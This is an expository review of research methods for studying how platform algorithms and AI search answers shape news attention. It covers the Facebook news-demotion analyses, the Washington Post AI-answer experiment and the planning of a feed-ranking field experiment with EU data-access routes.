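These estimates depend heavily on the rise in non-news reactions, which is the least secure part of the study. In the raw data, non-news pages averaged 31% more reactions per post in 2023 than in 2020, but only 13% more per page over the year. The model's figure is larger because of how it weights pages and periods.

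Demoting news also frees space for other posts, so Facebook's change may have affected the comparison series directly. But news was such a small part of the median user's feed that removing all of it would make room for only about 7% more of everything else, so most of a 78% rise would need another explanation. One possibility is that sport was recovering from the pandemic's disruption in 2020, since seven of the 21 pages belong to sports leagues or tours. If something boosted those pages but not news, comparing the two exaggerates the algorithm's effect.

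The researchers checked whether news and non-news reactions had moved in parallel before 2021 and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the trends were parallel, because the intervals were so wide that one series could have grown twice as fast as the other between two periods without the test detecting it. It is therefore uncertain how much of the well-established fall in news reactions the algorithm caused.

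### When did the algorithm change?

An interrupted time series analysis requires the date of the change being studied, but Facebook often introduces changes gradually. The Warsaw researchers therefore used software to search the data for abrupt shifts, found 11, and then looked for announcements that might explain them.

This method avoids relying on the company's dates, but it makes it easy to find an announcement that seems to match a shift. The researchers listed 399 policy announcements over the nine years, or about one every eight days, so any shift would fall within a month or two of several announcements. They narrowed the list by considering how important each announcement was and whether its expected effect matched the direction of the shift. Even so, the spring 2022 shift came around 11 April, before Facebook announced wider tests in May and worldwide use in July. Facebook may have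 begun the rollout earlier than it said, or something else may have started the decline. The researchers found no clear cause for a further shift in October 2022.

McNally and Bastos, in *The news feed is not a black box*, started instead with 52 documented changes to Facebook's feed between 2011 and 2020 and looked for effects on engagement with about a million Guardian articles. Engagement with hard news shifted roughly three weeks after a change. Starting from the dates gives researchers less freedom to pick a convenient explanation, but it misses changes that Facebook never announced. Either approach would benefit from a placebo test, which repeats the analysis with randomly chosen dates to see how often it finds an "effect" where no change took place.

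Reactions to news nearly doubled after Facebook stopped demoting it, but this does not establish that the policy change caused the rise. The software's estimate for the start of the rise is around 9 December 2024, a month before the announcement, though the range extends to 12 January. The change of president could also have increased interest in news. Compared with non-news pages, the rise was not statistically significant (a ratio of 1.74, with an interval from 0.83 to 3.66). The paper says that only low- and medium-quality outlets benefited, but it estimates almost the same proportional rise for high-quality outlets (57%) as for low-quality ones (61%).

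News organisations often have less evidence about the effects of algorithms than researchers with nine years of data. Devpolicy's *Are social media algorithms killing Pacific news?* (2026) reports that Pacific outlets' Facebook views collapsed in June 2026. The head of Vanuatu's national broadcaster warned that a foreign platform could cut the visibility of local journalism without consultation. A sudden fall at several outlets is a good reason to suspect the algorithm, but page statistics alone cannot confirm that it was the cause.

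### Posting, audiences and views

The 40 outlets published about 618,000 posts in 2020 and 613,000 in 2023, so the fall in reactions per post was not largely due to outlets spreading the same audience over more posts. Total reactions per outlet also fell, by 79% for low-quality outlets, 72% for medium-quality ones and 58% for high-quality ones.

A shrinking audience is also an unlikely explanation. The researchers cite evidence that Facebook's US user base was stable and that the share of Americans who used it for news rose from 28% to 32%. Visits to a subset of the outlets' own websites stayed fairly steady. Those steady visits make a general loss of interest in news less likely, but they also limit what the study can show about public attention, because people may have reacted to less news on Facebook while reading as much of it elsewhere.

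The study measures reactions because view counts were available for only some posts. Among those posts, the ones with more views usually had more reactions (a correlation of 0.79), but the number of views per reaction could still have changed from year to year. If a typical news post went from 1,000 reactions, with 50 views per reaction, to 500 reactions, with 80 views per reaction, its reactions would halve but its views would fall by only 20%, from 50,000 to 40,000.

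There is evidence that such ratios change. Bruns (2026), in *How Facebook's Algorithmic Tweaks Affected Engagement with News URLs over Time*, summarises a conference talk by Fabio Giglietto about 130,000 links shared on Facebook in the US. The number of views per share varied considerably over six years, and it shifted when Facebook began to penalise partisan sharing in 2020. Shares are not the same as reactions, but the finding suggests that researchers should not convert either into views at a fixed rate.

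### Share and volume

As the first section explained, a topic's volume can rise while its share falls, so the choice of measure matters. In this invented example, an election campaign begins between the two weeks:

| Topic | Posts, week 1 | Share | Posts, week 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 300 | 15% | 360 | 12% |
| Election | 200 | 10% | 1,140 | 38% |
| Everything else | 1,500 | 75% | 1,500 | 50% |
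| Total | 2,000 | 100% | 3,000 | 100% |

People wrote 20% more about hospitals, but hospitals' share of the discussion fell by a fifth. Volume is the right measure for a health minister who wants to know how many people are complaining. A researcher who wants to know whether the election is crowding out other issues should look at the share, but also check the volume, because the share can fall even when people write more about hospitals, as they did here.

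King and colleagues measured the volume of discussion about a topic. Because the coin toss balanced everything else on average, a higher volume also implies a higher share of discussion, unless the articles increased discussion of other topics by an even larger proportion.

### Keyword drift and automated accounts

The way researchers count posts can also create apparent shifts in attention. Keyword drift occurs when the words people use for a topic change but the search terms don't. The World Health Organization renamed monkeypox "mpox" in November 2022, so a search for "monkeypox" alone would have shown attention falling as people adopted the new name. If people write 1,000 posts a month about a disease, and a keyword list finds 80% of them in January but 50% in June, the count drops from 800 to 500 even though the amount of discussion hasn't changed. Drift can also inflate a count when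 a keyword gains a second meaning.

Researchers can correct for this by hand-coding a sample in each period, including posts that the keywords missed:

true number = posts found × share of those that are relevant / share of all relevant posts found

Drift matters less between neighbouring weeks, which King and colleagues' experiments compared, than over nine years. But even in those experiments, an article could change the words people used. If a story about a "maternity ward" led people to use that term instead of "birth unit", a search for "maternity ward" would find more posts even if discussion had not increased. The Warsaw study avoided this problem by classifying whole pages as news or non-news.

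Bots can also make public attention appear to rise or fall when it hasn't. If bots write 300 of the 1,000 weekly posts on a topic and the platform deletes them, the volume falls by 30% although no person has posted less. King and colleagues checked 200 posts by hand, half from treated weeks and half from control weeks. They judged that bots had written 28 of them, at the same rate in both groups.

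That sample is too small to rule out bots. With 100 posts from each kind of week, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If bots had written all the additional posts, their share in treated weeks would have risen only from 14% to about 22%, which the check could easily have missed. The number of accounts posting also rose, by 3,287 on the first day, so a few very active bots cannot explain the result. Ruling out a large network of bots would take a bigger sample or a second analysis that excludes every account that looks automated.

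## AI answers in news search at The Washington Post

Seventy-seven percent of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The experiments on health issues showed that a slanted summary can shift attitudes. Even a fair summary might narrow what people read about if they read only the summary instead of opening several articles. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*.

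### Who saw the answers

The experiment ran for 38 days, from 1 October to 7 November 2024, just before the Post launched the feature as Ask The Post AI. Everyone searched the same archive. The control group got the usual ranked list of articles, while the treatment group got the same kind of list with an AI answer above it that cited up to five articles. To produce the answer, the software finds relevant articles and a language model summarises them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. At launch, according to infoDOCKET's *Experimental Research Tools* (2024), the tool drew on articles published since 2016 and gave no answer if it found nothing relevant enough.

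The Post designed and ran the test. The researchers analysed its records afterwards and did not pre-register their outcomes. Under their agreement, the Post could review the paper only to identify proprietary information.

The Post used a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, to assign each browser to one of two groups at its first search. Someone who searched on both a laptop and a phone therefore counted as two readers and might have seen AI answers on only one device. That would tend to make the groups look more alike than they should.

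A bigger problem is that the share of readers assigned to the AI answers changed from day to day, and the Post did not disclose the intended ratio. Suppose it gave answers to 20% of 1,000 readers on an ordinary day and 50% of 1,000 on election day. Election-day readers would then make up 71% of the treatment group but only 38% of the control group, so the treatment group would read more about politics even if the answers had no effect.

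Lee and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly shuffling the group labels among readers who first searched on the same day, keeping each day's group sizes the same. A gap caused only by the mix of days would also appear in the shuffled data, so they counted an effect as significant only if it was unusually large compared with the gaps in that data. The shuffling corrects the significance tests but not the headline percentages, which are simple differences between the groups. However, adjusting for the week of the first search and 12 reader characteristics hardly changed the estimates.

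The groups also differed slightly before anyone saw an answer. For example, 64% of the control group had entered the site through the homepage, compared with 60% of the treatment group. Together, these differences are larger than chance would explain. The Post says that assignment did not depend on who the readers were, but the researchers did not have the code or logs to check this.

Data cleaning could have added to the imbalance. The researchers removed readers whose searches looked automated, such as those searching at nearly fixed intervals, and readers whose first search they could not reconstruct. This removed 24% of the control group and 17% of the treatment group. Since AI answers changed how people searched, a filter based on search patterns might have removed different kinds of people from each group. The difference in removal rates could also have a harmless cause, such as more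 bots on days when few readers got answers. It is somewhat reassuring that the characteristics recorded at a reader's first visit predicted assignment about as weakly after cleaning as before.

### Sorting the archive into topics

To measure the variety of what people read, the researchers identified each article's topic using BERTopic, a topic model that doesn't need topics to be defined in advance. It converts each article into numbers that represent its meaning, groups articles with similar numbers, and describes each group by its typical words.

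The model produced 62 topics from 370,654 articles. Lee and colleagues dropped four that were not really news subjects, such as routine weather forecasts and sports broadcast listings. Each article has a share for each of the remaining 58 topics, and its shares add up to 1. An article that is 60% about politics and 40% about economics adds 0.6 to politics and 0.4 to economics. An AI answer's share for each topic is the average across the articles it cites.

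One topic covers most of US national politics, while the Post's advice columns are split across at least three. A reader who opens three advice columns can therefore seem to have wider interests than one who reads about a budget vote, a Senate race and a presidential debate.

### Shared information, concentration and popularity

Shared information means reading on the topics that reach the most people. Lee and colleagues ranked the 58 topics by how many control readers had opened an article mainly about each, and took the top 14, which include immigration, abortion, Israel and Palestine, cooking, and housing. Each reader's total consumption on those 14 topics averaged the equivalent of 0.676 articles in the control group and 1.144 in the treatment group, an increase of 69%.

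Consumption on the other 44 topics rose even more, by 95%, so the shared topics fell from 50% to 46% of total consumption.

Concentration describes how unevenly reading is spread across topics, whichever topics they are. One measure is the effective number of topics. If *p*ᵢ is the share of reading on topic *i*, then:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The other measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. The paper describes a version that is 0 when all topics have equal shares and 1 when a single topic has everything. With *n* topics sorted from the smallest share to the largest, that version is:

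Gini = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *p*ᵢ / (*n* − 1)

(*Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) prints this formula with an extra "1 −" in front, which reverses the scale.)

With four topics, the two measures work like this:

| Shares of the four topics | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 0 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 70% | 2.56 | 0.60 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the Gini is (−3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.7)/3 = 0.60. The result depends on how many topics are available. A reader who divides their time equally among four of the Post's 58 topics has a Gini of 0.95, because the other 54 get none. This is why the Gini for individual readers hardly changed, from 0.953 to 0.940, while the average effective number of topics rose from 4.58 to 5.55 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.86 to 1.08).

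Popularity depends on which topics people read, so it can change when concentration does not. Someone who switches from reading only about national politics to reading only about golf still has an effective number of 1, but has moved to a much less popular topic. The ten most-read topics in the control group made up 41.1% of that group's reading and 36.7% of the treatment group's.

### One reader's variety and the whole audience's

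Concentration can be measured for each reader or for the whole audience, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. If every reader follows the same four topics equally, the effective number of topics is 4 for each reader and 4 for the audience. If 58 equal groups of readers each follow a different single topic, the effective number is 1 for each reader and 58 for the audience.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used a mathematical model and simulations to show how a recommender can make each person's choices more varied but total sales less varied. The recommender introduces each customer to new products, but it often introduces similar customers to the same ones. At the Post, the whole audience's effective number rose from 44.4 to 46.4, so the AI answers did not have this side effect during the experiment.

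A gain in diversity measured over 38 days may not last. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening with recommenders that kept learning from users' choices. In the music data, people who relied more on recommendations had more varied consumption at the end than those who relied on them less. But consumption became less varied over time at every level of reliance, apparently including none, so the simulation does not show that the recommender caused the decline.

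### How reading can become both broader and more shared

Readers covered more topics and also had more in common, which can happen when they consume more. Suppose Ana reads one article about hospitals and Ben reads one about storms. Each has an effective number of 1, and they share nothing. Each then also gets an AI answer. Ana's is half about storms and half about golf, and Ben's is half about hospitals and half about housing. Both now have an effective number of 2.8. What they share is the smaller of their two amounts for each topic, added up across topics, which gives 0.5 for hospitals plus 0.5 for storms, or 1 in total.

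Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014), in *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, an observational study of a music recommendation service, found two ways that people's purchases came to have more in common. One was a volume effect, in which people bought more and so were more likely to have something in common. The other was a product-mix effect, in which people bought a more similar mix even after allowing for volume.

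If answers count as consumption, the volume effect at the Post is clear, with total consumption per reader up 82%. The evidence that readers' mixes of topics became more similar is much weaker. The average similarity between two readers' topics rose from 0.026 to 0.068, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. But a pair scores zero if either reader has no measured consumption, which was true of 40% of control readers and only 11% of treatment readers. Both readers had measured consumption in a little over a third of control pairs and about four-fifths of treatment pairs. Among those pairs, average similarity was about 0.070 in the control group and 0.086 in the treatment group, a rise of roughly a fifth.

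Even the direction of this smaller difference is uncertain. When Lee and colleagues compared only pairs with measured consumption and gave each article a single topic instead of shares of several topics, the treatment readers were less alike than the control readers.

### Does seeing an answer count as reading it?

All the headline figures depend on counting each answer that appears on the screen as equal to one opened article. In other words, they add a measure of exposure, the displayed answer, to a measure of engagement, the opened article. Most of the effects shrink or disappear without the answers:

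| | Control | Treatment, articles and answers | Treatment, articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.676 | 1.144 | 0.685 |
| Readers reached by a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective topics, average reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Effective topics, whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Share of the ten most popular topics, whole group | 41.1% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

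When only articles are counted, the difference in individual concentration is not significant, and slightly fewer readers in the treatment group opened anything about a shared topic. The shift towards less popular topics is the best-supported of the three results because it also appears in the articles people chose to open.

The reason for that shift is unclear. Treatment readers did not search for less popular topics, and the articles cited in the answers were no less popular than the ordinary results for the same search, though the comparison covered only a minority of searches. One possible explanation is that treatment readers browsed less. After a search, 10.8% of their next steps were to the homepage or another non-article page, compared with 15.5% in the control group. Homepages tend to feature the day's biggest stories.

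An answer is also shorter than an article. The published totals imply that the average answer had about 70 words and the average opened article about 1,200. By word count, treatment readers received 14% more information than control readers, rather than 82% more. If answers were weighted by length, shared information would rise by about 5% instead of 69%. Lee and colleagues tested a smaller adjustment, counting each answer as half an article, which gives a rise of 35%.

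Word counts may understate the value of an answer, since a good summary can convey the main point of a long article. Opening an article reflects a reader's choice, but it is also an imperfect measure of reading, because people don't read everything they open. Readers spent about 0.15 seconds on an article page for each word in the article, or 400 words a minute, which is faster than most people read.

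Treatment readers spent 13 seconds longer on search pages per search, which is consistent with reading some of the answers, though they could have spent the extra time looking through the sources. In an eye-tracking study, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), people on average paid more attention to the early part of a chatbot's response than to the rest. If people do the same with news answers, they may miss any topic that comes up only near the end.

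Follow-up searches, which made up 21.6% of next steps in the treatment group and 10.4% in the control group, are harder to interpret. A reader might search again out of curiosity or because the answer didn't help, and either way the next answer adds to measured consumption. A feature that kept answering the wrong question could therefore raise the total.

The absence of a click is just as ambiguous, because someone may leave without clicking when the page has already answered their question. Search companies call this "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test in which clicks rose while predicted good abandonment fell.

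### Are the answers broader, or only their sources?

The method assigns each answer the topics of its sources, even if the answer covers only some of them. If someone asks when a hospital will close and the software cites one article each about the hospital, housing and local elections, a one-sentence answer giving the date would count as equally about all three topics.

This affects the researchers' check on whether treatment readers seemed to read more broadly only because they consumed more. They drew two random articles or answers from each reader, and the effective number was still higher in the treatment group, at 4.67 against 3.71. But two answers can draw on ten articles, so the treatment group's sample may still have covered more articles.

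When Lee and colleagues also applied the topic model to the text of the answers, the increase in effective topics per reader was 4.22 instead of 0.97. This supports the direction of the result, but such a large jump suggests a measurement problem. A model built from full articles may spread a 70-word text over many topics because it is too short to classify clearly, and that would look like variety.

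The size of the increase also depends on the topic model. When the researchers refitted the model with a different random seed, the arbitrary number that starts its calculations, it produced 72 usable topics and the increase fell to 0.32. When they used only articles and answers that could be measured with both models, and averaged the sources slightly differently, the increase was 0.36 with the original model and 0.47 with the new one. All of these estimates are positive, but they vary too much to treat 0.97 as a precise effect.

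The individual figures are also hard to interpret because they include only readers with at least two articles or answers. Answers appear automatically, so 61% of the treatment group qualified, compared with 30% of the control group. The comparison is therefore no longer between randomly assigned groups, and the extra treatment readers may have had different interests to begin with. The whole-group figures largely avoid this problem because they include everyone's measured consumption.

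### A single newspaper

The Post's readers could search again or open a cited article without leaving its site, whereas an answer on Google can end the visit. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without a summary. At the Post, 14% of treatment readers' searches led straight to a cited article, and about 21% of searches in each group ended the session.

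The Google study was observational, so the searches that produced summaries may have been ones that needed no further reading. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for features such as the length and wording of the search. They collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page. Still, the contrast is large enough that the Post's small rise in article reading, about 6% per reader, may not hold for general search engines.

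An answer based on one newspaper's archive also cannot show whether AI search widens or narrows the range of publishers people rely on. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, traced what five AI models searched for and cited when asked about the 2026 US Senate races. Grok often read the New York Times, while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Two people who asked different models about the same ten topics could get their information from very different sources.

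The Post experiment compared pages with and without an AI answer, and the paper does not describe either page as personalised. So although the paper's title refers to filter bubbles, the experiment did not test for one in the sense of a narrowing caused by personalisation. The study does give some evidence against the separate worry that AI answers confine people to fewer topics.

### Topics are not viewpoints

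A reader who sees one article for and one against abortion rights has an effective number of 1, if both articles are entirely about abortion. Another who reads only conservative opinion pieces, one each on abortion, immigration, guns and climate, has an effective number of 4. The second reader counts as more diverse, although only the first has read both sides of an argument. The effective number therefore does not measure ideological segregation, which the Facebook studies measured by comparing liberal and conservative audiences.

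Topic scores also don't measure whether readers share the same information. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that two people who have both read about Israel and Palestine may have read different facts or opposing accounts. They also warn that a summary can leave out qualifications or obscure disagreement between its sources. If five cited articles disagree and the answer reports only one position, the topic scores are the same as if it had reported every position.

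The scores also don't measure accuracy, so an answer that gets the facts wrong counts as just as broad and just as shared as an accurate one with the same citations. Semafor's *‘Iterate through’* reports that Ask The Post AI can make basic errors, and SAN's *News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game* reports that the Post is now rolling the tool out more widely.

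## Planning a study that joins text, experiment and network data

The Washington Post's records showed what readers searched for and opened, but not how they felt about it or what they shared. Measuring those as well requires coded text, survey answers and network data on the same people. Suppose a team wants to test whether demoting hostile political posts in a feed changes what people see, feel and share. In this hypothetical study, the team uses a browser extension on X, as Piccardi and colleagues did, but runs the experiment for 12 weeks instead of ten days.

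### The estimand and its three outcomes

The team wants to estimate the average effect, after 12 weeks, of assigning someone to a feed that moves hostile political posts down, compared with X's own order, while everyone else's feed stays the same. The study population is American adults who support one of the two main parties, use X on a computer and agree to install the extension.

The team measures what people see by the hostile share of the posts on their screens, and what they feel by their warmth towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Warmth is the main outcome, so it determines the sample size. The team measures what people share by the number of hostile posts each person writes or reposts each week, counting zero for anyone who posts nothing. It doesn't use the hostile share of posts among people who posted, because that share would fall if the new feed led some angry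 users to stop posting, even if nobody had become less hostile.

### Linking the records by person and time

| Record | When the team collects it | What each row contains |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | Whenever the person opens X | Person code, time, post number, X's position for the post, position shown |
| Coded text | Once for each post | Post number, label, classifier version |
| Surveys | Before the start, week 6, week 12 | Person code, date, answers |
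| Follows | Weekly, from before the start | Person code, account followed, date |

The post number links each feed record to its label, and the person code links feeds to surveys and follows. The times show which posts someone saw before a survey, since only those can have affected their answers. Weekly follow lists show who added an account and when, which Gauthier and colleagues had to infer.

Recording both X's order and the displayed order shows which posts the extension moved. After the first few days, however, X's order in the treatment group is no longer what those people would have had without the study. They have seen and liked different posts, and X's algorithm uses those reactions, so the valid comparison is with the control group.

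The team should not rely on the same classifier both to demote posts and to measure the result. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts are hostile and the classifier detects eight of them. If the extension pushes those eight out of sight, the classifier will detect no hostile posts among those displayed, although two remain. People who don't know which group each post came from should code a random sample of displayed posts, so that the team can estimate the true figure and correct the automated labels.

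### What to fix in advance

The registered plan should name the exact version of the classifier, the full prompt, the model's settings and the score at which a post counts as hostile. It should also specify how far such posts drop, whom the team will exclude from the analysis and how it will correct label errors. If the team plans to score how divided the follow network is, the plan should also name that score and the null model.

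A company can update or withdraw a hosted model halfway through a study. An open-weight model, which the team can download and keep, avoids this problem. With a hosted model, the team can set aside 500 posts and have the model relabel them every week to see whether the labels change. If they do, the team can relabel all the stored posts with a single version for the analysis, but it can't change what participants already saw.

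The plan should also compare the two groups week by week, in case X changes its ranking partway through, as Facebook did in 2020.

### How many people the study needs

The team wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, which is 1 point if the SD of warmth is 20. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) SD. The true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the usual threshold for significance, plus 0.84 so that 80% of repeated experiments would pass it. Solving for *n* gives:

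*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in SD. Three adjustments make the figure more realistic:

| Assumption added | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 7.84 / 0.05² | about 6,300 |
| 85% of the treatment group keep the new feed | divide by 0.85² | about 8,700 |
| Starting warmth correlates 0.7 with final warmth | multiply by (1 − 0.7²) | about 4,400 |
| 25% do not complete the final survey | divide by 0.75 | about 5,900 recruited |

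Compliance has such a large effect because the formula squares it. If 15% of the treatment group remove the extension and it has no effect on them, the average effect falls to 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425 SD. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the control group gets the new feed, which is reasonable with an extension. If 15% of the control group did get it, as can happen when both feeds are a click away, the figure in the second row would be about 12,800.

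The starting survey greatly reduces the number of participants needed because its answers explain 49% (0.7²) of the variation in the final answers. To get the full reduction, the team has to include starting warmth in a regression. Subtracting it from final warmth instead would require about 5,200 finishers per group rather than 4,400.

The remaining assumptions are groups of equal size and spread, one main outcome, a two-sided 5% test and participants who don't affect one another. Recruiting extra people makes up for the precision lost to dropout, but not for bias if the new feed influences who drops out.

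Recruiting about 11,800 people in total would be difficult but not unprecedented. Stray and colleagues had 9,386 people in their extension study, though only 53% completed a later survey. At that completion rate, this study would need about 8,400 recruits per group. If the true effect were 0.027 SD, their pooled estimate, it would need about 20,000 per group even if only 25% dropped out.

The sample is more than large enough to measure the change in what people see, since Piccardi and colleagues cut hostile posts by 91%. It may be too small to measure changes in sharing, because most people post little and a few post a great deal.

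### When participants affect one another

Interference occurs when one participant's treatment changes another participant's outcome. If Ana's feed becomes calmer and she reposts fewer attacks, her friend Ben sees fewer attacks, even if he is in the control group.

Suppose a calmer feed makes a user 2 points warmer towards the opposing party, and having all their friends on calmer feeds would add another point. Changing everyone's feed would then raise warmth by 3 points. An experiment with a few thousand volunteers scattered across X would find an effect of only 2 points, because hardly any of their friends take part. The difference would still be 2 points if the experiment individually assigned half of all X users to the calmer feed, because about half of everyone's friends would then have it and both groups would gain half a point.

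Cluster assignment gives the same feed to a whole community of people who mostly follow one another. If 80% of ties stay within communities and half the communities get the new feed, 90% of treated users' friends have it, compared with 10% of control users' friends. The difference between the groups is then 2 + (0.9 − 0.1) × 1 = 2.8 points, close to the full effect.

But clusters need more people, because members of a community tend to give similar answers. The required sample grows by this factor:

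1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of participants per cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same cluster. With 50 participants per cluster and a correlation of 0.02 after adjusting for starting warmth, the factor is 1.98. Each group would then need about 8,800 finishers instead of 4,400, spread across roughly 175 communities.

A team with a browser extension would also gain almost nothing from cluster assignment. If one in 20 members of each community volunteered, the estimate would rise only from 2 points to 2.04. Individual assignment is therefore better for this study, as long as the team does not present the result as the effect of changing X for everyone. Cluster assignment makes sense if a platform can change the feeds of whole communities.

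### Changes in what people produce

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that because ranking rewards some messages, people learn what to post, which gradually changes the content available to everybody. Even whole communities are too small to reveal this effect of a platform-wide change, and short experiments could find little persuasion even if ranking was making the supply of information worse.

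A senator, for example, writes the same post for followers in treated and control communities. If demotion greatly reduces the audience for hostile posts, the senator may write fewer of them. Both groups would see that change, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The senator might also learn to write insults that the classifier doesn't recognise, and the benefit measured in the first 12 weeks would then shrink.

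The argument in Clementson's commentary needs a different kind of test. A platform could randomise the ranking by country or by period, much as King and colleagues randomised news stories by week, and measure what politicians and news outlets publish. But creators need time to notice what works, so each period would have to last months, which would make precise estimates even harder to get.

### Why adjusting for exposure can mislead

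If the treatment group ends up warmer, the team will want to know whether seeing fewer hostile posts was the reason. Mediation analysis is meant to separate the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step, here exposure, from the rest. The usual method adds the number of hostile posts each person saw to the regression. This can produce false results even in a perfectly randomised experiment, because exposure after assignment depends partly on people's own characteristics.

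In this example, the new feed has no effect on anyone's feelings:

| Type of user | Hostile posts seen daily, control | Hostile posts seen daily, treatment | Warmth in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen partisans | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Casual users | 10 | 3 | 40 |

Comparing people who saw the same number of hostile posts can mislead, because they may be different kinds of people in each group. Here, those who saw 10 are keen partisans with a warmth of 20 in the treatment group, but casual users with a warmth of 40 in the control group, so the new feed appears to make people 20 points colder. A regression would show a harmful direct effect and a beneficial effect through exposure that cancel out, although neither exists.

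Adjusting for pre-experiment partisanship would solve the problem only if the survey measured it well and no other trait affected both exposure and warmth. A better solution is to randomise more of the process. A third group could have an equal number of non-hostile political posts demoted. If that group's warmth did not change and the main treatment group's rose, the hostility of the posts would be a more likely cause than the reduction in politics. The third group would require another 5,900 recruits.

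### Ways to get access

The choice of platform and method depends on what researchers can change and record. Ordinary access to platform data has shrunk. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X withdrew its free interface for academic research in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later.

| Route | Can researchers change the feed? | What can they record? | Main difficulty |
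|---|---|---|---|
| Platform partnership | Yes, if the company agrees | Complete logs, including phones | The company chooses its partners and sets limits |
| Browser extension | Yes, on a computer | Posts on that screen | It misses phone apps |
| Data donation | No | Whatever the platform puts in a user's file | Few people may donate, and files differ |
| Open platform | Yes, with their own feed or app | Public posts and what their feed supplied | Users may differ from those elsewhere |
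| Article 40 | No | Public data and, with approval, exposure logs | Applications are slow and demanding |

In data donation, people download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Open Sesame?*, recommend it mainly as a complement to other sources, for example to check data that a platform has supplied. In the invented study, donated files could show how much participants used X on their phones.

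Open platforms let outsiders build parts of the service. On Bluesky, anyone can run a custom feed that other users can choose, so researchers could offer one feed in two randomly assigned versions, with and without demotion. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, argue that this approach combines a real social network with independence from the company, whereas partnerships with platforms are "rare, ad hoc, and highly selective". They caution that researchers have only partial control and must keep up with changing software. Interference also remains possible, because the feed's users still reply to and repost one another.

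Bluesky's public data are unusually rich. For *Predicting Custom-Feed Returns for New Bluesky Posts* (2026), researchers collected 17.8 million public posts in one week and recorded which of them appeared in 5,000 custom feeds. These data show which posts the feeds offered but not which ones any person saw.

The team should build both versions of the feed instead of using an existing feed as the control. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, compared posts with identical text and similar age in the top 50 of 1,366 Bluesky feeds. In 33% of the matched sets, one copy made the top 50 and another did not. Authors new to a feed tended to do worse, and lost 74% of direct comparisons even when they had more followers than the other author. An existing feed could therefore differ from the experimental one in much more than how it treats hostility. Before choosing Bluesky, the team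 would need to check that it could recruit enough supporters of both parties there.

The extension is the most practical route for this study because it works on a platform where the earlier experiments found effects, and it doesn't need X's agreement.

### Article 40 requests in late 2026

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

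The law gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under Article 40(12), they ask a platform directly for public data, such as politicians' posts. Under Article 40(4), they ask a national regulator for non-public data, which can include what users saw. The regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, decides. If it approves a request, the platform can propose changes but cannot simply refuse.

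Access to public data has improved. Klinger and colleagues report that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. X has been slower. In December 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million for breaking the Act (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The decision bars platforms from using prices to restrict research and from banning scraping (automated copying of web pages) by contract, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave it six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

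Non-public data have been much harder to get. Researchers have been able to apply for access since late October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved any applications (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). A team planning a study in late 2026 should not rely on getting these data.

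One rejection shows how strict the process is. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the research team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and were rejected almost four months later for failing five of seven requirements. They had not justified the data and time periods in enough detail or shown that their security was adequate. They had also not proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority making the decision.

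Researchers applying for data must also show that they already have funding, but funders usually want to know first that a project will have its data.

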